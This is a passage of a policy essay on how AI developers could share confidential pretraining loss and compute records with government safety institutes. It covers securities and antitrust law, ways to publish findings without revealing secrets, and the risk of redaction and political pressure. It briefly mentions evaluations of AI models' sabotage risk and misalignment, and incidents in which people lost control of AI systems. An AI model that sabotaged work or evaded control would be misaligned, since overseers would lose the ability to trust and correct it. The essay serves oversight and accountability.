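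Reporting to a government also would not settle whether developers may legally agree to slow down. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Pachocki's limits as something rival developers would agree on, along with ways to check each other's safety claims, whereas Kaplan describes limits that each developer could adopt individually. A company is generally free to hold back its own models, but a joint promise to do so restricts what competitors sell and invites an antitrust challenge. An institute could do the checking so that rivals never saw each other's records, but the joint promise would carry the same legal risk.

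### Inside information at a listed company

Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026, so some of its training records may now be inside information. Under American securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For uncertain events, courts consider both how likely the event is and how much it would matter. A flagship model clearly missing its forecast would probably be material, but the results of an ordinary small run would not. Anyone may trade on the losses Kaplan published, but the compute behind them is still private.

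Anthropic could give such records to an institute without publishing them. Regulation FD bars listed companies from giving material news only to market professionals or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, and a testing institute is neither. Its staff would have to avoid trading on the news or passing it to people who might. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that the ban on insider trading covers federal employees.

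An institute would need to list everyone who had seen the figures and restrict their investments across the industry, not only in Anthropic. News that scaling had failed at one large developer could also move the shares of chipmakers, cloud companies and other developers. In 2024 a jury found a drug company executive liable for insider trading because he had used confidential news about his employer to buy options in a similar company.

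Securities law might also make some of this information public. Listed companies must describe in their regular reports any known trend that is reasonably likely to have a material effect on their business. They don't have to announce every bad result immediately, but they may not tell investors that scaling is working while hiding records that show otherwise. If Anthropic did that, a curve in an institute's files would be evidence of what the company knew. Its lawyers might therefore advise against sharing the curve voluntarily, however well the institute could protect it.

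### Whether confidentiality brings out more

METR's experience is the best evidence that companies will share sensitive information in confidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, apart from the redactions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Bot Mutiny reports that in the autumn Anthropic also let METR see data on training compute that it keeps from the public. But METR cannot regulate anyone, and a company might be more guarded with a government.

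Confidentiality has not always been enough to get governments access to models. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. UK AISI already tests models in confidence, but a request for loss-versus-compute data would be new and more unusual.

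A more direct test is under way in Parliament. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business and science committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish operations, refused on 4 December on the grounds that the redacted material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for the material in confidence by 11 December. Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity might justify withholding it from publication but did not rule out giving it to a committee confidentially.

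If Anthropic agrees, that will be good evidence that a promise of secrecy can persuade a company to share data it would otherwise withhold. A refusal would be weaker evidence about confidential sharing with UK AISI, because a committee of politicians has less experience protecting technical secrets than the institute does, and its members have more reason to talk about what they read.

OpenAI, by contrast, published its losses voluntarily. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped other companies would follow. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and every other frontier developer to do so, ideally in a form that allows comparison between models, and said that if Anthropic thought loss was a poor measure, it should explain why. Four days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's losses and discussed the measure's drawbacks. Kaplan presents this as a response to Pachocki, so the public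 calls may not have mattered. But Kaplan could not have responded to OpenAI's chart if OpenAI had sent it to an institute in confidence.

A confidential channel could reduce what companies publish, because a company that reports to an institute can tell everyone else that the matter is being handled. Governments could lessen this risk by not accepting in confidence what other developers already publish, which now includes losses by date.

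Compulsory sharing might also lead companies to stop collecting awkward information. In 2025, METR raised this concern about risk disclosures. It is a serious objection to requiring reports on dangerous behaviour, which a company can choose not to look for, but a weak objection to requiring loss curves. Engineers need to watch the loss to know whether a run costing many millions of dollars is working.

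### What the public gets in return

Secrecy would be easier to defend if the institute could name a decision that depends on the data. Evidence of a real slowdown might affect how much electricity a government plans for, how it judges export controls on chips, or how soon it thinks it needs new safety rules. UK AISI and CAISI do not make those decisions, so the data would affect them only if the officials responsible used the institutes' advice. CAISI has reportedly stopped publishing its research. If it received a loss curve, kept it secret and advised nobody, the public would gain nothing from the arrangement.

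Companies also offer a public reason for secrecy. If AI is advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, information that helps slower developers catch up makes the problem worse. Larsen and colleagues describe how this could happen under a limit on loss. Developers would still have an incentive to find better recipes, which would accumulate unused until someone leaked or stole them. The longer the limit lasted, the more a leak would speed up whoever received it. This is a strong argument for protecting recipes. It is weaker for compute totals, which show the size of an improvement but not how to make it, and it hardly applies to losses.

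Secrecy means outsiders have to trust conclusions they can't check. White accepts that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and calls this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne answers that the company's reasoning reinforces concerns that frontier developers put competition ahead of public safety. Anthropic itself argued for openness in September, when it released its measurements of the pace of AI development. It wrote that the public needs more information while the world considers whether to slow that development.

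Publication also brings in people an institute would never have thought to consult. Within days of OpenAI's release, readers had proposed several explanations of its curve. METR's analysis had left out the one gw favoured, which suggests that even specialists can miss a plausible explanation. A small team working in secret would have had the compute figures needed to test such explanations, but it could have tested only those its own members thought of.

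## How findings could reach the public

An institute that has promised to keep a company's records secret can still publish something about them. It could release data, such as a loss of 0.814 at 100 units of compute, or only its conclusion, such as that the model did worse than the company's scaling law predicted. In either case, it could also say how confident it is and why.

Publishing the data lets outsiders quickly do their own analysis. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham published theirs two days after OpenAI released its losses. A conclusion published without the data can mislead even when it is true. If UK AISI had announced in December 2025 that OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved since GPT-4, many readers would have taken this as confirmation of a plateau, unless the institute had added that it had not seen the compute figures.

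In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR withheld most of the important data but described its confidence in detail. According to Brinsa, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Scores on Anthropic's capabilities index had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR explained that this interval covered only the uncertainty in each model's score, and that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

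A directive forbids American intelligence analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. An institute could easily cause the same confusion. It might judge a shortfall very likely if the company's figures are right, but have little confidence in those figures because nobody has checked them.

### An average that gives away the third company

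An anonymous trend, such as an average across developers, looks like the safest thing to publish. It fails when there are few developers. Suppose that three companies' losses fell by 0.05, 0.06 and 0.10 in a year, and that an institute published the average, 0.07. If the first two companies later publish their own figures, anyone can compute the third:

3 × 0.07 − 0.05 − 0.06 = 0.10

OpenAI and Anthropic have just published figures of this kind. If an institute had released an average of their figures and Google DeepMind's on 1 November, using each company's own measurements, anyone could have calculated Google's figure from the other two less than five weeks later, when Kaplan posted Anthropic's curve.

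Rounding doesn't help much. If 0.07 is a rounded figure, the true average is between 0.065 and 0.075, and the third company's improvement is between 0.085 and 0.115. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 would hide the company better, but the institute would then publish 0.05 for any true average from 0.025 to 0.075. Loss could be falling a third as fast as the year before without changing the published number. A median reveals less than an average. Here the median is 0.06, which shows only that the third company improved by at least that much.

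Statistical offices have the same problem when a few firms dominate an industry. Many of them refuse to publish a total with fewer than three contributors. They also commonly apply the p-percent rule, which stops the second-largest firm from working out the largest firm's figure too precisely. The office publishes a total only if:

T − x₁ − x₂ ≥ (p/100)·x₁

T is the total, x₁ and x₂ are the largest and second-largest contributions, and p is a safety margin that the office chooses. The left side is the combined contribution of all the other firms. It is also the amount by which the second-largest firm would overestimate the largest firm's contribution if it subtracted its own from the total and used the remainder as its estimate.

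In the example, the total is 0.21 and the left side is 0.05. With a p of 10, the rule requires only 0.01, so the average passes. But the rule assumes that each contributor knows only its own figure, which is no longer true once two companies publish theirs.

When a figure fails the test, the office leaves it out. The US Census Bureau prints a "D" in its place. The office often has to remove a second figure as well, since readers could otherwise recover the first by subtracting everything else from a published total. These methods work only before publication. If a company later published its own losses, an average that the institute had already released could become revealing, and the institute could not withdraw it. Making companies promise never to publish their losses would prevent this, but it would deprive the public of information more useful than the average.

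An average of the companies' losses would be weak evidence about scaling. Anthropic's recent losses are around 0.25 and OpenAI's around 0.75, each on its own scale, so a 10% fall at OpenAI would move the average three times as much as a 10% fall at Anthropic. The institute could instead average the percentage gaps between forecast and result, but an average gap of 1% could mean that all three companies missed by 1%, or that two were exactly right and one missed by 3%.

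Withholding the names of individual models is not much safer, as dprkay's guesses about the identities of METR's numbered models suggest. Because there are so few companies, an institute would do better to ask each one for permission to name it when publishing a finding.

### Grades, delays and closed briefings

A named finding does not have to contain any figures. The institute could use a short scale of grades and fix the rules for each grade before it sees the data. The thresholds here are invented:

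| Grade | Rule |
|---|---|
| No shortfall | The loss of the latest large run is no more than 0.5% above the forecast |
| Possible shortfall | The loss is more than 0.5% above the forecast, but the rule for a shortfall does not apply |
| Shortfall | Two successive large runs are each more than 2% above their forecasts |
| No finding | The company has finished no large run since the last grade, or its records are incomplete |

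The 0.5% limit is roughly the largest error in the good forecasts described earlier, while the 2% limit is a matter of judgment. In the worked example, the 100-unit model missed its forecast by about 3%. Its grade would be "possible shortfall", because a single run can fail for reasons unrelated to scaling. If the 1,000-unit model then missed by 6%, the grade would change to "shortfall".

Rivals can learn little from the grades. Even a rival that knows the company's published training losses cannot calculate its compute from a grade of "no shortfall", because the rival does not know the constants in the company's scaling law. Investors would learn more, especially from a bad grade, so the institute should release grades to everyone at once while stock markets are closed.

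Publishing the figures later would let outsiders check the grade. The US Federal Reserve uses a similar delay when it lends to banks through its discount window. Customers might rush to withdraw their money if they heard immediately that their bank had borrowed, so the Fed publishes the names and amounts about two years later, as the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires. An institute could grade a training run in 2027 and publish its loss and compute in 2029. If it published a hash of the figures with the grade, it could later prove that nobody had altered them.

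A two-year delay makes the figures much less useful for decisions. Officials who wondered in December 2025 whether pretraining had stalled would not have received the compute figure for GPT-5.2 until December 2027, long after OpenAI's pretraining loss had begun to fall again. Delayed figures are more useful for checking the institute than for informing policy.

A closed briefing would inform the public only indirectly, through legislators who could question the institute's staff about the figures and then say publicly whether the published finding was a fair summary. The House science committee has already met representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and the AI company Hugging Face at a briefing on 15 September about incidents in which people lost control of AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in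 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and see METR's full report.

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has a more settled procedure, in which members read secret material and publish reports with asterisks marking the deletions. The prime minister can insist on deletions after consulting the committee, so the arrangement depends partly on the government whose work it examines.

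### Who has been able to cut the text

No testing institute has published a finding about scaling from a company's confidential loss records. Institutes and evaluators have published other findings about AI models, on terms that varied widely.

The AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. By then the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The report combined some of these results into trends in fields such as chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. Aggregation makes more sense for test results from 30 models than for pretraining losses from three companies.

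In September 2025, CAISI published scores for named models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek had released the models' weights, so CAISI could test them without the company's help and had no secrets to protect. The joint British and American tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024 are a better precedent, because the institutes had access before release and still published each model's scores by name.

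METR has the most experience with companies' secrets. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5, and Lucas Sato of METR later listed what METR had removed from it. That October, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The terms of METR's publications in 2026 also varied.

| Publication | Who could cut or veto text | What stayed out |
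|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, trends report | The institute made the selection; its full terms with developers are not public | All results outside the selection |
| CAISI, DeepSeek evaluation | CAISI | No confidential company data was involved |
| METR, GPT-5 report | OpenAI had to approve it | Wording of a checklist of assurances, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report |
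| METR, sabotage review | Anthropic redacted its own report, and METR saw both versions | Passages that METR thought Anthropic was justified, on balance, in removing |
| METR, four-company risk report | Each company could redact or anonymise its own information, but none could veto the report | Some supporting detail and some unflattering claims |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, misalignment review | Anthropic could veto or redact any of it | Nothing |
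| METR, acceleration assessment | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic could have vetoed the misalignment review but asked only for small changes. It had narrower rights to cut material from the acceleration assessment, but used them heavily. This is probably because the two drew on different material. The misalignment review relied only on a report that Anthropic had written. For the acceleration assessment, according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR saw pretraining metrics, the training compute used in each domain and forecasts of a future model's metrics. An institute studying scaling would ask for much the same records, so it should expect a company to redact nearly everything except the conclusions.

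METR secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. These disclosures are limited, but they let readers see where the public case is weaker than the private one.

Some omissions never appear as redactions. In the four-company pilot, METR let companies leave silently at any point before they approved the use of their information. It mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR disclosed all of these practices. An institute that announced a shortfall at one company and none at another would invite the kind of comparison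 METR tried to avoid.

A METR team is now inside Anthropic, and the company can require it to make redactions only in agreed categories. But as EconoTimes points out, Anthropic also decides whether a passage belongs in one of those categories. An institute should ask for an outside arbiter, perhaps a retired judge with a technical adviser, to settle disputes over these decisions.

### How regulators published bank stress tests

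Bank regulators have used confidential records to publish findings about named companies. In a stress test, a regulator estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would have enough capital left. The Federal Reserve tested the 19 largest American banks in early 2009. That May it published the results for each bank but kept the detailed loan records secret. Ten of the banks needed to raise about $75 billion in total.

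The banks saw preliminary results first, and The Wall Street Journal reported that several had bargained over them. Bank of America's shortfall fell from more than $50 billion to about $34 billion. Some of the changes may have been justified, but outsiders could not tell which. The government had also promised capital to banks that could not raise it privately, which made it safer to publish bad news, but a developer whose scaling had stalled would have no such promise.

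European regulators published the results of stress tests on 91 banks in July 2010, and only seven failed. Ireland's two biggest banks passed, but by November Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. In the 2011 round, regulators published about 3,000 figures per bank, including holdings of government debt, so analysts who distrusted the official scenario could apply a harsher one.

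An institute could similarly publish how each company did against a forecast it had registered, and keep the training records private. The Irish case suggests that a pass based on weak assumptions can be worse than no result, and that outsiders need enough detail to try other assumptions. Regulators could demand the banks' records, but UK AISI and CAISI would need each developer's consent.

### A model finding

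A public finding could be as short as this invented one:

> Company A's largest pretraining run of early 2027 ended with a loss within 0.5% of the forecast the company registered beforehand, so we find no shortfall from predicted loss. We compared the run with eight smaller ones using the same recipe, scored the finished model on our own text, and checked the compute against training logs at the company. We have high confidence in the comparison. We did not see the training data or any runs the company did not register, and we did not examine post-training.

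A press office would be most tempted to cut the last sentence. Without it, newspapers could report that a government institute had found no slowdown in AI, when it had examined only one stage of training at one company.

If the model had missed its forecast by 3%, the first sentence should give the grade as "possible shortfall" and add that a single run can fail for other reasons. The second and third sentences could stay the same. Fixed wording would make it harder for a company to negotiate softer language when the news is bad.

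Underneath, the institute should state whether Company A was allowed to cut anything, whether it did, and whether the cuts affected the conclusion, as METR does in its redaction summaries. The company should see a draft so that it can correct errors. In the four-company pilot, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made clear that it was not asking for approval.

### When the finding is unwelcome

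A developer could stop sharing after a bad grade. METR admits that its need for good relationships with companies affected how it designed the pilot and how hard it resisted redactions. A reader commented under METR's summary, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." On 5 November, METR published the unwelcome finding that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, but after one month it is too early to tell whether METR will lose any access as a result.

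The institute could reduce this risk by signing each company up for several years and announcing any withdrawal. Letting companies leave silently was reasonable in a pilot, but it would ruin a series meant to detect a slowdown, because companies with bad results would be the most likely to leave. Companies also have a reason to stay, since a government body's finding of "no shortfall" would be valuable to a developer raising money for a larger run.

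Readers might also treat silence as bad news, and they could be right to. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a company has fallen short. Suppose also that the institute stays silent 80% of the time after a shortfall, and 10% of the time otherwise because its staff are busy. The probability of a shortfall, given silence, is:

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 0.47

In a related case, METR warns its staff that if they confirm they do not have access to something, listeners can work out by exclusion what they do have. The remedy is to publish a grade for every participating company on fixed dates, and to use "no finding" only for reasons set out in advance. This would still reveal a little, since a rival could learn that a company had finished no large run in the past six months. Companies would have to accept this when they joined.

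Ministers may prefer one finding to another. A government courting investment from AI companies would like to hear that scaling still works, while one wanting to postpone regulation might prefer to hear of a slowdown. The UK government cited transparency and better public understanding among its reasons for publishing the trends report, but it also wanted to highlight the institute's "world-leading technical work". Ministers can also influence when findings are published. In October 2019 the Intelligence and Security Committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson, then prime minister, who did not clear it for publication until after the general election that December.

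Statisticians protect official figures from political interference partly by announcing publication dates in advance and deciding for themselves what to publish. In 2017 Britain's Office for National Statistics also stopped letting ministers see its figures a day early. An institute could adopt these practices, but they cannot fully protect officials whom a president can dismiss. In August 2025 President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures. CAISI's staff would be at least as exposed. If a developer agreed to share its records with both the British and American institutes, each could publish its own grade, and neither government could suppress the finding alone.

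Replication is the hardest problem. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, outsiders can also see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. METR's November assessment fell short of this standard. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

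Even limited data can help outsiders check a finding. dprkay redrew METR's graph of capability scores in several ways, including one without trend lines. The points also fitted a different account fairly well, in which scores jumped with Anthropic's Mythos models and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. An institute could release its analysis code with an invented dataset so statisticians could look for mistakes in the method before the real figures came out.

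To let outsiders study the real figures, the institute could copy the US Census Bureau's research data centers. There, outside researchers with approved projects work on confidential business records in secure rooms, and officials check the results for anything revealing before releasing them. The institute's researchers would need to have no financial ties to developers, and a company might reject some of them. But they could test their own hypotheses. For example, someone who found gw's account of OpenAI's flat years convincing could check it against the compute figures.
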